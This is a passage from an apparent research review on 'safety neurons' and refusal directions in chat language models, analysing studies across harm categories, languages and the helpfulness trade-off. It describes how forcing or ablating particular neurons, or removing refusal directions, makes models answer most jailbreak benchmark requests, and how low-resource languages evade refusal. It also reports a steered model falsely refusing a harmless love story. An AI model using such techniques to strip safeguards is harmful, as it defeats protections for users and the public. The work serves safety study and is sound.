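Most of these themes are much narrower than the neurons' effect on refusal. Forcing the Qwen3-4B neuron to an extreme value made the model comply with 98 of the 100 JailbreakBench requests, few of which can have been about pornography. The text the researchers searched may partly explain this mismatch. Pornographic spam is common on the web and instructions for making weapons are rare, so a neuron that responds to both could look like a detector of pornography. These neurons also respond to harmful requests at the formatting tokens before a chat model's answer, which ordinary text lacks. Forcing a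 neuron to an extreme value can also affect refusals that it doesn't normally influence.

A neuron's theme can still show up in the refusals it causes. When the researchers pushed the Qwen3-14B neuron further in its harmful direction, the model refused to write a love story about two characters who never meet. It claimed that the platform's guidelines did not allow romantic content.

Of the two other neurons that can disable refusal in Qwen3-14B, one also responds to explicit content. The other responds to ways of getting around rules, such as software piracy and drug trafficking, and at its opposite extreme to prosecutions and official investigations. Forcing any one of the neurons was enough to disable refusal across HarmBench. If each controlled refusal of only one kind of harm, as the different themes might suggest, forcing it should have left refusals of the other kinds in place.

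Kazemi and colleagues argue that the neurons respond to intent rather than to particular words. Part of their evidence is that the same neuron responded when someone asked how to murder a person but not to the phrase "murder of crows". The Qwen3-14B neuron also distinguished strangling someone from killing a computer process.

These examples show that the neuron doesn't respond to "murder" wherever it appears. They don't show that the neuron recognises intent, because the requests in each pair also differ in grammar and in most of their other words. A neuron that responds to "murder" only as a verb would give the same results. The researchers' larger test on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones is better evidence, though the neurons made some errors.

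Some neurons are tied to the subject matter of one kind of harm. In three Qwen3 models, Kazemi and colleagues found a neuron that responds to text about suicide. Amplifying it made the models mention suicide in answers to nearly all of 20 innocent prompts, such as a request for a poem about the ocean. The experiment tested what the models write about, so it does not show that these neurons help them refuse.

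### Do different harms have different mechanisms?

Most of the evidence on this question concerns directions in the residual stream, not neurons. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate refusal direction for each of 11 categories in three chat models. The categories include kinds of harm, such as hate speech and help with crimes, and other reasons for not complying, such as requests that lack information or treat the model as human.

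In Gemma-2-9B, most pairs of directions for different kinds of request had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and several were close to perpendicular. Yet adding almost any of them to the residual stream made a model refuse nearly everything, including harmless requests. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions act as a single control over whether the model refuses, and differ mainly in how they make it refuse. For example, the direction for requests that treat the model as human produced refusals stressing that the model was not a person.

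At full strength, this test can't distinguish between two directions that both make a model refuse everything. However, the pattern was similar at lower strengths. The direction for incomplete requests was an exception, as it left Qwen's refusal rates almost unchanged.

Removing directions revealed more differences between categories. In 26 of 33 cases, removing a single category's direction eliminated less than 20% of refusals on a mixed set of requests. Removing a direction computed from all 11 categories together eliminated 70–87%. The categories therefore seem to share much of their mechanism, but a direction from one category often fails to capture it.

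The results for safety are hard to reconcile, though. The paper reports that removing a direction derived from safety refusals nearly eliminated refusals of harmful requests, while refusal rates in the non-safety categories stayed at 30–50%. But in the mixed test, removing the direction for general safety eliminated at most 14% of refusals.

Two other studies also separate the decision to refuse from the form the refusal takes. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) found that the directions for two categories of refusal in Gemma-2 are about 75 degrees apart. Adding one of them at moderate strength changed the wording of refusals without changing the decision. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compared refusals based on a lack of knowledge with those based on safety. Adding the direction for either kind generally made models refuse more,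 but the reasons the models gave differed between the two directions.

Categories of refusal are not the same as categories of harm. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, studied harm more directly, using 11 categories and three chat models. For each category they wrote 100 pairs of closely matched requests, such as a plan for secretly growing cannabis indoors and the same plan for tomatoes. The average difference in the residual stream gave a vector v for that category. A mixture of all the categories gave a general harm direction, ĝ, scaled to length 1. They then removed the general part from each category's vector:

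remainder = v − (v · ĝ)ĝ

If ĝ is (1, 0) and v is (3, 1), the remainder is (0, 1), the part of v that distinguishes this harm from harm in general.

The researchers added these remainders while the models judged whether harmless requests could cause harm. The remainders for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence had the largest effects in all three models, while several others had almost no effect. The ranking of the categories was very similar across the models, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.97.

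Their effects on refusal were less consistent between models, and the models did not always refuse requests they judged harmful. In Qwen, the remainder for hate raised the share of requests judged harmful by 61 percentage points but made the model refuse only 1% of them. The remainder for illegal activity raised that share by 5 points and made the model refuse 7%.

Most of the remainders also strengthened the general harm signal in later layers, although they contained none of it where the researchers added them. A neuron that responds to only one kind of harm could therefore contribute to a general refusal mechanism without directly adding to the general harm signal, but nobody has shown that individual neurons do this.

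Few studies of neurons break their results down by kind of harm. Li and colleagues ran the weight-row method on 12 sets of requests that each covered a single harm, such as drugs, copyright or human trafficking. If the neurons were specific to kinds of harm, more similar sets of requests should select more of the same neurons. The correlation between similarity and overlap was only 0.12 to 0.28 across models, so similarity accounted for at most about 8% of the variation in overlap. For methods that select individual weights, the correlation was 0.51 to 0.77.

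This is weak evidence against neurons specific to particular harms, because the researchers did not switch off the neurons from one set and measure refusal on the others. Eswar and colleagues intervened separately for each kind of harm, and had to remove far more rows to increase refusal of medical and legal requests than of requests involving hate or crime. A more complete test would select neurons using one kind of harm at a time and measure how switching them off affects refusal for every other kind.

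### What an average can hide

A drop in a model's average refusal rate doesn't show whether the neurons that were switched off matter for every kind of harm. Suppose a benchmark contains ten requests for each of ten kinds of harm, and switching off some neurons lowers a model's refusal rate from 100% to 10%. If the model still refuses one request of each kind, the neurons matter for every kind of harm. If it still refuses all ten requests about self-harm and none of the others, then its refusals about self-harm don't depend on these neurons at all.

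The problem is worse when categories differ in size. If only 4 of 100 requests concern self-harm, those four can't change the average by more than four percentage points.

Benchmark results can differ between types of harm. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) tested how well multimodal AI assistants understand six types. Sexual and psychological harm were among the hardest for most models, and some models with high overall scores did badly on them. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* recommends reporting results for each category of refusal, since an attack that defeats one may leave another intact.

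An average success rate near zero or 100% leaves little room for differences between kinds of harm. When Kazemi and colleagues forced the neuron in Qwen3-4B, the model refused at most two of the 100 JailbreakBench requests, so the intervention must have worked on at least one request from every kind of harm that has more than two in the benchmark. In Qwen3-1.7B, the attack success rate was 77%, and the other 23 requests could be spread over many kinds of harm or include every request about one or two of them.

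## Are safety neurons the same across languages?

Safety neurons are only partly the same across languages. Lists of safety neurons made from different languages overlap far more than expected by chance, but less than lists made from different requests in one language. Findings differ on how much the shared neurons contribute to refusal.

Models often refuse less reliably outside English. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) report in *Who Transfers Safety?* that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 10% of the harmful requests in the MultiJail dataset when they were in English and 66% when they were in Bengali. One possible explanation is that the same neurons produce refusals in every language, but Bengali requests fail to activate them. Another is that each language has its own safety neurons, and the model never developed enough of them for Bengali.

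### How much do the lists overlap?

Zhao and colleagues ran their weight-row method separately on harmful requests in English, Italian, Chinese, Thai and Vietnamese, keeping only neurons that mattered for every request in a language. For languages x and y, they then calculated

overlap(x, y) = neurons on both lists / neurons on y's list

In three chat models, the result was typically below 30%. The researchers conclude that each language has its own safety neurons and that safety doesn't transfer between languages.

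An overlap of 30% is far more than chance would produce, because the lists are very short compared with the whole model. Suppose a model has a million neurons and each list contains 5,000 of them, or 0.5%, about the share that Zhao and colleagues switched off in their ablation tests. Two random lists would have about 25 neurons in common, or 0.5%, while lists with a 30% overlap have 1,500 in common, 60 times as many. The true multiple is somewhat smaller because safety neurons cluster in certain parts of the network. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, where 77% of safety neurons are in attention, random lists with the same split between attention and MLP would overlap by about 1%.

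Agreement between languages can be compared with agreement between lists from the same language, as well as with chance. In Li and colleagues' test of this method, described earlier, 57–62% of all the selected neurons in these three models appeared on all ten lists, so any two lists of equal length shared at least that percentage. Changing the language therefore seems to cut the agreement by about half or more, which means Zhao and colleagues did find a real difference between languages.

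Their conclusion about transfer goes beyond this evidence. They did not switch off the neurons found in one language and measure refusal in another, and the shared neurons, though a minority, could still account for most of the refusal behavior. However, some of the shared neurons may help process any kind of text, as noted earlier.

### The neurons that other languages share with English

Zhang and colleagues reach almost the opposite conclusion, that refusal in weaker languages depends on a small set of neurons shared with English. They compared English with Chinese, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Afrikaans and Nepali, and searched only the attention matrices. For each language, they

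1. collected 802 harmful requests with refusals and 1,000 ordinary requests with normal answers;
2. scored each neuron by how much the model's output changed, on average, when they switched it off;
3. took the top 3% of neurons in each layer on the harmful requests, and removed any that were also in the top 3% on the ordinary ones.

They call the result the language's monolingual safety neurons. Its shared safety neurons are the ones that English also has:

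shared(language) = monolingual(language) ∩ monolingual(English)

Each language therefore has its own shared set, and the study doesn't identify one set common to all seven. The reported size of under 0.3% of neurons also follows largely from the 3% cutoff. More than 90% of the top neurons for ordinary requests were also among the top neurons for harmful ones, which leaves less than a tenth of that 3%.

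These results are compatible with the overlaps Zhao and colleagues found. If 30% of the neurons on a Thai list are also on the English list, Zhang and colleagues would call that 30% the shared set. Researchers still dispute how much refusal depends on the shared set, which Zhang and colleagues tested by switching neurons off. The table gives average attack success rates, as judged by GPT-4o. AdvBench-x is a translation of the AdvBench requests.

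| Model and requests | Before | Shared neurons off | Before | Full monolingual sets off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, AdvBench-x | 18.1 | 27.6 | 15.6 | 41.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AdvBench-x | 34.3 | 40.7 | 30.2 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, MultiJail | 22.1 | 34.0 | 19.9 | 52.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MultiJail | 35.1 | 40.7 | 31.5 | 67.5 |

Switching off random neurons raised attack success rates by at most 2.8 percentage points, so the shared neurons contribute to refusal. But the paper describes switching them off as comparable in effect to switching off the full sets, and the table doesn't support this. In Qwen3-8B on AdvBench-x, switching off the shared neurons raised attack success by 9.5 points, while switching off the full sets raised it by 25.9.

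The two "before" columns differ because the first covers only the six other languages, while the second also includes English. Including English can't explain why removing the full sets had a larger effect than removing only the shared neurons. Even if removing the full set had made Qwen3-8B answer every English request, the average for the other six languages would still have been 31.7%, compared with 27.6% after removing the shared neurons. For Llama-3.1-8B, the same calculation gives 61.5%, compared with 40.7%. On AdvBench-x, the shared neurons therefore account for at most about 70% of the full set's effect in Qwen and less than a quarter in Llama.

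The comparison may still understate the importance of the shared neurons. In earlier ablation experiments, refusal often persisted until researchers had switched off enough neurons, then collapsed. Switching off a smaller set might not be enough to cause that collapse, even if each neuron in it matters more. A better control would be to switch off an equal number of safety neurons that the language does not share with English.

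Zhang and colleagues also report that languages with more monolingual safety neurons are safer, but this seems inconsistent with their own figures. In Qwen3-8B, 94.2% of the top neurons for ordinary English requests were also top neurons for harmful ones, compared with 90.8% in Bengali. If every list contains 3% of each layer's neurons, removing the neurons shared by both lists leaves Bengali with about 60% more safety neurons than English, even though Bengali is much less safe.

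### Do MLP neurons show the same pattern?

The two studies reveal little about MLP neurons, since one searched only attention and the other found most of its neurons in attention. Three other papers from 2026 fill part of the gap. Fei Shen is an author of all three and of *Who Transfers Safety?*, so they are not independent confirmation.

The clearest results come from *Safety Kernel* (Xie, Shen and colleagues, 2026). Its units are the outputs of matrices in the MLP block. The reported percentages are consistent with counting the gate and up outputs, which would give each MLP neuron two units. Setting either output to zero also sets the neuron's activation to zero, so if these are the units, the test amounts to ablating MLP neurons.

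They ranked these units in English, Chinese, Italian, Korean, Thai and Bengali by how much more strongly each one responded to harmful prompts than to safe ones. The score combines the size of this difference with its size relative to the unit's normal variation. Of the top 5,000 units in each language, they kept those on all six lists, about 1,050 in Qwen3-8B and 1,350 in Llama-3.1-8B. Six random lists of 5,000 units would almost certainly have no unit in common.

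The table shows average attack success rates on MultiJail.

| Units switched off | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.4 | 26.5 |
| Random, as many as in the shared set | 17.6 | 24.2 |
| Shared by all six languages | 69.1 | 71.6 |
| All 5,000 for each language | 76.8 | 76.4 |

Here the shared units make up only about a quarter of each list but produce close to 90% of the full sets' effect, far more than in the attention study. This is good evidence that a common set of MLP neurons can control refusal in several languages.

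This is weaker evidence that these units are important because they are shared. A unit counts as shared only if it ranks in the top 5,000 for all six languages, so the shared units probably rank near the top of every list. The 1,050 highest-ranked units from a single language might be just as important.

The set of safety neurons shared across languages doesn't seem to depend much on which languages the researchers chose. Leaving out one language enlarged the set by 8.3% on average, with increases ranging from 4% for Italian to 17.6% for Bengali. If each language mostly had its own safety neurons, adding a language should shrink the set much more.

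Xie and colleagues also tried to restore safety across languages. They averaged the shared units' activity while the model wrote refusals in English and Chinese, then added a multiple of this average while it answered in other languages. The attack success rate fell from 20.2% to 12.0% in Qwen3-8B, from 36.0% to 30.7% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 5.2% to 3.2% in Gemma-2-9B. The same units can therefore make a model safer in several languages, but the benefit was much smaller than the damage from switching them off.

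Related languages may share more safety neurons. Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models*, selected MLP neurons in a Qwen model that accepts images as well as text. They ranked neurons by average activation and the length of the output vector, then excluded those that also ranked highly on harmless inputs. French, German and Spanish overlapped with one another by around 55–60%, while Chinese overlapped with European languages by around 30–40%. Overlap was higher when the harm was mainly in the text than when it was mainly in the image. Some of the extra overlap between European languages could come from similar vocabulary rather than anything related to safety.

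In *One Anchor for All* (2026), Shi, Shen and colleagues ran a version of the control missing from the attention study. They took neurons that respond to both harmful text and harmful images, and separated those that English shares with at least one other language from those specific to one language. With harmful text, switching off the shared neurons raised attack success from 19.6% to 51.0%, while switching off the language-specific ones raised it only to 26.4%. With harmful images, attack success rose from 30.7% to 50.4% when the shared neurons were off and to 34.8% when the language-specific ones were off. The shared neurons had the larger effect, but the comparison is fair only if the two groups were similar in size. The shared group may have been larger, because English had to share a neuron with only one other language for it to count.

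### Where in the network do languages meet?

How much safety neurons overlap across languages may depend on which layers a study searches. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, studied Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model built for English and the major Indian languages, in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. A simple classifier could identify the language from the residual stream with 99.6% accuracy near the start of the network and 96% at the end, but only 40% in the middle, compared with 17% by chance.

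In these middle layers, the model also represents harm in nearly the same way across languages. The researchers calculated a harm direction for each language from matching harmful and harmless requests, using the same subtraction that gives the refusal direction. The directions for the Indian languages had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 with one another and 0.90 with English. The English direction was longer, at 37.4 compared with 22–25 for the others, so the model separated harmful from harmless requests more clearly in English.

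Adding the harm direction at every generated token turned 65% of the harmful answers tested into refusals and made the model refuse only 4% of harmless requests. Adding a random direction of the same length turned about 13% of harmful answers into refusals. Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the model detects harm in all six languages and that the failure to refuse happens later.

Their evidence about later layers is more tentative. Most layers of Sarvam-30B contain 128 MLP blocks, called experts, and send each token to six of them. In each layer, the researchers identified the ten experts whose use correlated most with whether a request was harmful. The overlap in these experts between English and the Indian languages, measured by the Jaccard index, was 0.43 in the middle of the network and 0.03 in the last layer, about the level expected by chance. Each expert has its own MLP neurons, so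 this could mean that different neurons turn the shared harm signal into a refusal in each language.

The low overlap in the last layer may also be noise. If the choice of experts there barely depends on harm, each top-ten list is mostly noise, and the lists would overlap only by chance. Swapping experts between languages would be a more direct test, but the researchers did not do this. The model also has an expert that processes every token, and its neurons could still serve all languages. Because the model writes most of its reasoning in English script even for Indian-language requests, its refusals may rely on English more than those of other models do. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an unrelated model, showed the same rise and fall in overlap.

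Similar evidence from sparse autoencoders suggests that the pattern varies between models. In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) compared eight languages in three models. For each language, they chose the five features in each layer that best predicted harmful answers and the five that best predicted harmless ones. Languages shared almost none of these features in early layers. In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, sharing peaked in the middle layers, although the features predicted safety best in late layers. In Qwen2.5-7B, sharing was highest in the late layers, where Arabic and Russian harm features had an overlap of 0.52.

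Zhao and colleagues found that removing safety neurons from the first layers was enough to stop their models refusing. If languages are still largely separate in those layers, the safety neurons there should differ more between languages than those in the middle of the network, which may help explain the low overlaps they found.

English was the most isolated of the eight languages. In the late layers, its overlap with any other language was at most 0.04 in Llama and Gemma and 0.13 in Qwen. These numbers are rough, because two lists of five features with only one in common have an overlap of 0.11. Even so, the low overlap reveals a weakness in defining shared neurons by comparison with English, as Zhang and colleagues do, because a neuron that helps the model refuse in Thai, Korean and Bengali but not in English would count as specific to each of the three.

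Upadhyaya and Sikdar also found that changing safety features can change the language of the answer. In one experiment, they removed Vietnamese features associated with harmless answers and replaced the harm features with Chinese ones. The share of output lines in Vietnamese dropped by 61 percentage points in Qwen and 0.4 points in Llama. The Vietnamese and Chinese features pointed in similar directions in Qwen but not in Llama. Features that look interchangeable for safety can also carry information about language, and the same could be true of neurons.

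### Does one refusal direction work in every language?

In 2025, Xinpeng Wang and colleagues reported that a refusal direction computed from one language also controls refusal in others, if the model refuses reliably in the first language. Few of the 14 languages they tested have little training data. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, and tested them in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that the model answered after Ivanova removed the refusal direction computed from each language.

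| Direction removed | English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 | 24.7 | 87.9 | 92.0 |
| English | 99.8 | 99.8 | 97.7 | 99.1 |
| Belarusian | 93.2 | 95.5 | 89.5 | 96.5 |
| Bashkir | 5.9 | 43.9 | 72.2 | 84.6 |
| Tajik | 33.2 | 71.9 | 88.6 | 92.0 |

The high numbers for Bashkir and Tajik are misleading because the model already answered most harmful requests in those languages. Ivanova therefore calculated how much of the remaining refusal each direction removed:

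effect = (answered after − answered before) / (100 − answered before)

Removing the English direction gives an effect of 0.81 on Bashkir, since (97.7 − 87.9) / (100 − 87.9) = 0.81. Removing the Tajik direction has no effect on Tajik, and removing the Bashkir direction makes the model refuse more in Bashkir.

Ivanova concludes that directions from languages with very weak safety don't reliably control refusal in any language. This fits Bashkir but understates the effect of the Tajik direction, which by the same formula is 0.63 on Belarusian and 0.30 on English. The Tajik direction therefore captures part of the shared mechanism, even though the model hardly ever refuses in Tajik.

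These directions are weak partly because the model's activations barely separate harmful from harmless requests in Bashkir and Tajik. On a standard measure of how distinct two groups are, English scored 0.36, Belarusian 0.17, Tajik 0.07 and Bashkir 0.05. When the groups overlap this much, subtracting one group's average from the other's gives a direction with little to do with refusal. Translation errors could also contribute, because Ivanova translated the requests by machine and checked them using Russian, Turkish and Farsi.

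Adding the English direction had a clearer effect, cutting the share of harmful requests answered from 92% to 43% in Tajik and from 88% to 41% in Bashkir. The model can therefore refuse in both languages when the signal is strong enough, which fits a shared mechanism that requests in these languages rarely activate. However, adding a refusal direction can also make a model refuse harmless requests, so the result doesn't show that the model recognises harm in Tajik or Bashkir.

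## Do safety neurons also serve helpfulness and other abilities?

Many of the neurons that change most in safety training also change most when developers train a model to be helpful. Chen and colleagues use this overlap to explain the "alignment tax", by which they mean that making a model more harmless makes it less helpful, and vice versa. They argue that this happens because the two goals require different activations of the same neurons. GreaterWrong's *Alignment Tax* defines the term more broadly to include the extra developer time and computing power an aligned AI system needs, and the performance it loses, compared with an unaligned one.

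### Seven kinds of preference training

The evidence starts with the seven neuron rankings described earlier, one for each of these preference datasets:

| Goal | Dataset | Training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | HH-Harmless (attempts to provoke harmful replies) | 42,537 |
| Safety | RewardBench, safety part | 740 |
| Helpfulness | HH-Helpful (requests for help or advice) | 43,835 |
| Helpfulness | Stanford Human Preferences (questions on 18 subjects, from cooking to law) | 348,718 |
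| Reasoning | RewardBench, reasoning part | 984 |
| Reasoning | Stack Exchange questions and answers | 18,726 |
| Information extraction | IEFeedback | 6,756 |

In Llama-2 and Mistral, the safety and helpfulness rankings correlated strongly with each other and much less with the other three. According to Paper Notes, the revised paper puts the correlation between safety and helpfulness above 0.95, the same figure as for safety runs that differ only in their random seed. By this measure, training for helpfulness instead of safety makes little difference to the ranking.

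The rankings differ more at the top. The models trained on HH-Harmless and HH-Helpful had about 15,000 top neurons in common. If each list contains 20,000 neurons, as in the main experiment, the two lists overlap by about 75%, compared with more than 95% for two safety runs. So perhaps 5,000 neurons on each list reflect the training goal.

The overlap is less remarkable than it looks next to the 5.7% that two random lists in Llama-2 would share, because the top neurons cluster in certain layers and the change score favours neurons that were already very active. Any preference training that shifts activations broadly, as Yang and colleagues found DPO does, could therefore put many of the same neurons at the top.

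### Does the overlap come from similar data?

HH-Harmless and HH-Helpful are both part of HH-RLHF, so training on either could teach a model the same general style of answering, and the shared neurons might reflect that style. Two comparisons suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. The rankings from RewardBench's safety part and Stanford Human Preferences also belong to the strongly correlated group, even though these datasets come from other sources. The rankings from the two parts of RewardBench correlate much less with each other, despite coming from the same collection.

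The Gemma results provide less support. The neuron ranking for the safety part of RewardBench was anomalous, and Chen and colleagues suspect that 740 examples were too few for a model with 688,128 MLP neurons.

Subject matter is harder to rule out as an explanation for the low correlations with reasoning. The safety and helpfulness data are mostly everyday conversation, while the reasoning data include a lot of code and mathematics. If the researchers ranked each model's neurons on prompts from its own dataset, the correlations could be low partly because the prompts covered different subjects.

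In another experiment, they kept the same SFT and DPO models and changed only whether the prompts used to rank neurons came from safety, helpfulness or reasoning datasets. Copying the neurons found on safety prompts improved safety the most. This is some evidence that safety training changes particular neurons mainly when the request is harmful, but it also means that rankings made on different text aren't fully comparable.

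Ranking the neurons in all seven models on the same text would remove this problem. Another useful control would be a model trained on HH-RLHF conversations to prefer something unrelated to safety or helpfulness, such as shorter answers. If its neuron ranking matched the safety ranking as closely as the helpfulness ranking does, the overlap would be weak evidence of a conflict between safety and helpfulness.

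### Swapping activations between the two models

To test whether the shared neurons affect both goals, Chen and colleagues copied their activations from the helpfulness model into the safety model, and the other way round. They used dynamic activation patching and scored the answers to BeaverTails questions for harm (the cost score) and for helpfulness. These are the changes reported in 2024:

| Model | Activations copied | Cost score (lower is safer) | Helpfulness score |
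|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Helpfulness into safety model | +9.7 | +9.3 |
| Llama-2-7B | Safety into helpfulness model | −12.9 | −3.5 |
| Mistral-7B | Helpfulness into safety model | +7.4 | +7.3 |
| Mistral-7B | Safety into helpfulness model | −11.9 | −1.1 |
| Gemma-7B | Helpfulness into safety model | +2.8 | +2.1 |
| Gemma-7B | Safety into helpfulness model | −8.3 | −2.9 |

In all six cases, one quality improved and the other got worse. The changes for Llama-2 are somewhat smaller in the revised paper. Paper Notes gives 7.3 for cost and 8.0 for helpfulness in one direction, and 10.1 for cost and 2.3 for helpfulness in the other.

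This experiment is good evidence that the shared neurons can affect both safety and helpfulness. It is weaker evidence for the alignment tax, because BeaverTails consists of harmful questions. A model that explains how to steal a car is, in a sense, more helpful than one that refuses, so some trade-off is built into the test. Users who complain that a model has become less helpful usually mean that it handles ordinary requests badly, which this experiment didn't measure.

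Copying activations also had very unequal effects in the two directions. Llama-2's safety model became 9.3 points more helpful when it received the helpfulness model's activations, so the helpfulness model must have started at least 9.3 points ahead, unless the safety model overshot it. When the helpfulness model received the safety model's activations, it lost only 3.5 points of helpfulness, or at most 38% of its lead, while its cost score fell by 12.9. By the same calculation, Mistral's helpfulness model lost at most 15% of its lead. Both helpfulness models became much safer and kept most of their lead, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the shared neurons force a choice between safety and helpfulness.

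A useful control would be to copy the neurons that appear on only one of the lists. If copying them produced the same trade-off, the overlap would not be the cause.

### The same conflict in reward models

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, looked for the conflict in reward models instead. These models score answers, and developers use the scores to train chat models. They trained three versions of each of six small reward models, one on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, one on the harmlessness part and one on both. They adjusted all the weights, so their results don't depend on (IA)³, but they share the problem that both kinds of data come from one collection.

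They selected the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation. The helpfulness and harmlessness lists overlapped by about 50%, compared with 30% for random lists with the same number of neurons in each layer. The overlap exceeds chance, but by much less than Chen and colleagues' figures suggest for their own models.

The researchers then switched off each model's selected neurons. One of their tests was XSTest, which contains both harmful requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous. The table, calculated from the paper's figures, shows how often each reward model preferred the right answer.

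| Trained for | Harmful requests, before → after | Harmless requests, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 99% → 71% | 6% → 33% |
| Helpfulness | 12% → 27% | 91% → 70% |
| Both | 86% → 52% | 64% → 61% |

The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness was visible before ablation. The model trained for harmlessness preferred to refuse almost every request, while the one trained for helpfulness nearly always preferred to answer. Training on both produced a compromise that did worse on each kind of request than the better of the two specialized models.

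Tanwar and Atanasova conclude from the ablations that each set of neurons promotes its own goal and holds back the other. But every figure in the table moved towards 50%, which is the score for guessing because the task is to choose between two answers. Removing any neurons that contribute heavily to the model's preference would have this effect, whatever they represent. The paper also reports that the scores shrank towards zero after ablation, which fits this simpler explanation.

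The evidence on the shared neurons is more convincing. In the model trained on both goals, switching off the shared neurons lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks. Switching off the neurons on only one list lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

The researchers also copied the shared neurons' activations into this model from each of the two specialists. They scored a task +1 if both specialists' activations moved the result in the same direction and −1 if they moved it in opposite directions. The average on harmlessness tasks was −0.5, compared with +0.375 for random neurons, which supports the claim that the two goals require different activations from the same neurons. But on helpfulness tasks the average was −0.04, compared with 0.09 for random neurons, so there was little sign of conflict.

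### Why knowledge tests can miss the cost

Safety neurons could also serve helpfulness even though switching them off leaves MMLU scores almost unchanged. MMLU tests knowledge, so a model could keep its score while becoming much worse at working out what a user wants, giving enough detail and avoiding needless refusals.

The two studies may also involve different neurons. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* switched off 0.1% of MLP neurons, whereas Chen and colleagues' shared set is about 4% of the MLP neurons in Llama-2. The smaller set could contain few neurons that matter for helpfulness.

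Chen and colleagues' rankings also give no reason to expect ablation to lower MMLU scores, because safety neurons overlapped much more with helpfulness neurons than with neurons for reasoning or information extraction, the abilities closer to what MMLU measures. A better test would be to rate how helpful an ablated model's answers to ordinary requests are. The ratings might rise, because the model would probably refuse fewer harmless requests.

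### What would show that a neuron is specific to safety?

A neuron is specific to safety if changing its activity affects how a model handles harmful requests but has little effect on anything else. Most experiments measure only the first part. Here are two invented sets of neurons that look identical on a benchmark of harmful requests:

| Neurons amplified | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
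|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 5% |
| Set A | 90% | 8% |
| Set B | 90% | 70% |

Amplifying a set of safety neurons could make a model better at refusing unsafe requests or just more likely to refuse any request. XSTest helps separate these effects because it has 250 harmless but sensitive prompts and 200 unsafe ones. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) used it to test a model after ordinary training on stock refusals, with GPT-4o judging the answers instead of a phrase search. The model refused 76% of the unsafe prompts and 9.2% of the safe ones. Amplifying safety neurons would have to do at least as well to be an attractive alternative to this training.

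Multiplying a neuron's activation is a fairer test of its specificity than setting it to a fixed value. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 on harmful requests and 0.1 on harmless ones. Doubling it gives 4 and 0.2, which barely affects harmless requests. Setting it to 4 on every request could make the model refuse everything, even though the neuron normally distinguishes the two kinds of request well.

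Few such measurements exist. Herring and colleagues doubled the activations of their selected neurons but show the results only for the lock-picking question mentioned earlier, which was one of the eight harmful prompts in their standard selection set. Llama-3.2-1B refused more firmly, and Qwen2.5-3B began repeating itself. Herring and colleagues give no refusal rate for harmless requests.

The patching test in *Perturbation Probing* made a model refuse harmless prompts by adding a signal that such prompts normally lack, so it doesn't measure specificity either.

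The most thorough figures come from Eswar and colleagues. They removed rows that promote compliance, rather than amplifying safety neurons. The edited model still answered nearly all of the matched harmless requests but refused most of a separate set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Testing only the matched requests would have made the edit look quite specific.

Switching off neurons that are specific to one behaviour should also leave other behaviours unchanged. *Perturbation Probing* applied its method to eight behaviours in Qwen3-4B, including factual recall, arithmetic, writing code and the choice between English and Chinese. It found 50 high-ranking neurons for each, but switching them off changed the behaviour in only two cases, refusal and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claims). A high rank for a behaviour is therefore not enough to show that a neuron controls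 it. To test specificity, researchers would need to switch off each set in turn and measure all eight behaviours.

Two results from the same paper suggest that such a test would find some side effects. When the researchers switched off the 50 refusal neurons, the model's answers to 7 of 17 prompts about suicide changed from unclear to a refusal. They think some of these neurons soften the model's phrasing, which is separate from controlling whether it refuses. In the smaller Qwen3.5-2B, switching off 20 neurons stopped the model from giving in when users repeatedly challenged correct answers, which it had done on 11 of 30 questions. But the change also made the model worse at correcting false claims in a single exchange.

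## Can safety neurons be used to make models safer?

Researchers have used safety neurons to predict harmful answers, and have trained or strengthened them to make models refuse more attacks. It is less clear that these neurons work better than other parts of a model would. Only two of the studies below compared their neurons with a random set of the same size, and in one the random neurons did almost as well.

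An attacker who knows about a defence can look for prompts that get around it, so a defence that stops older attacks may still fail against new ones. A defence can also make a model safer simply by making it refuse more requests, including harmless ones, which makes the defence less useful.

### Predicting harmful answers

Chen and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether a model's answer will be harmful before the model writes it. They recorded the activations of safety neurons at the last token of each prompt, let the model answer, and labelled the answer harmful if its cost score was above zero. The classifier uses logistic regression, which multiplies each neuron's activation by a weight and adds up the results.

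They trained it on BeaverTails and tested it on four other collections of prompts. The table gives its accuracy for Llama-2-7B, in percent. The random neurons had the same distribution across layers as the safety neurons.

| Neurons used | JailBreakLLMs | HarmBench | HH-RLHF-Harmless | RedTeam | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 safety | 78.2 | 76.0 | 77.8 | 79.1 | 77.8 |
| 150 random | 74.4 | 69.2 | 78.0 | 78.6 | 75.0 |
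| 1,500 safety | 80.5 | 72.5 | 82.8 | 81.6 | 79.4 |
| 1,500 random | 80.8 | 69.1 | 83.4 | 82.2 | 78.8 |

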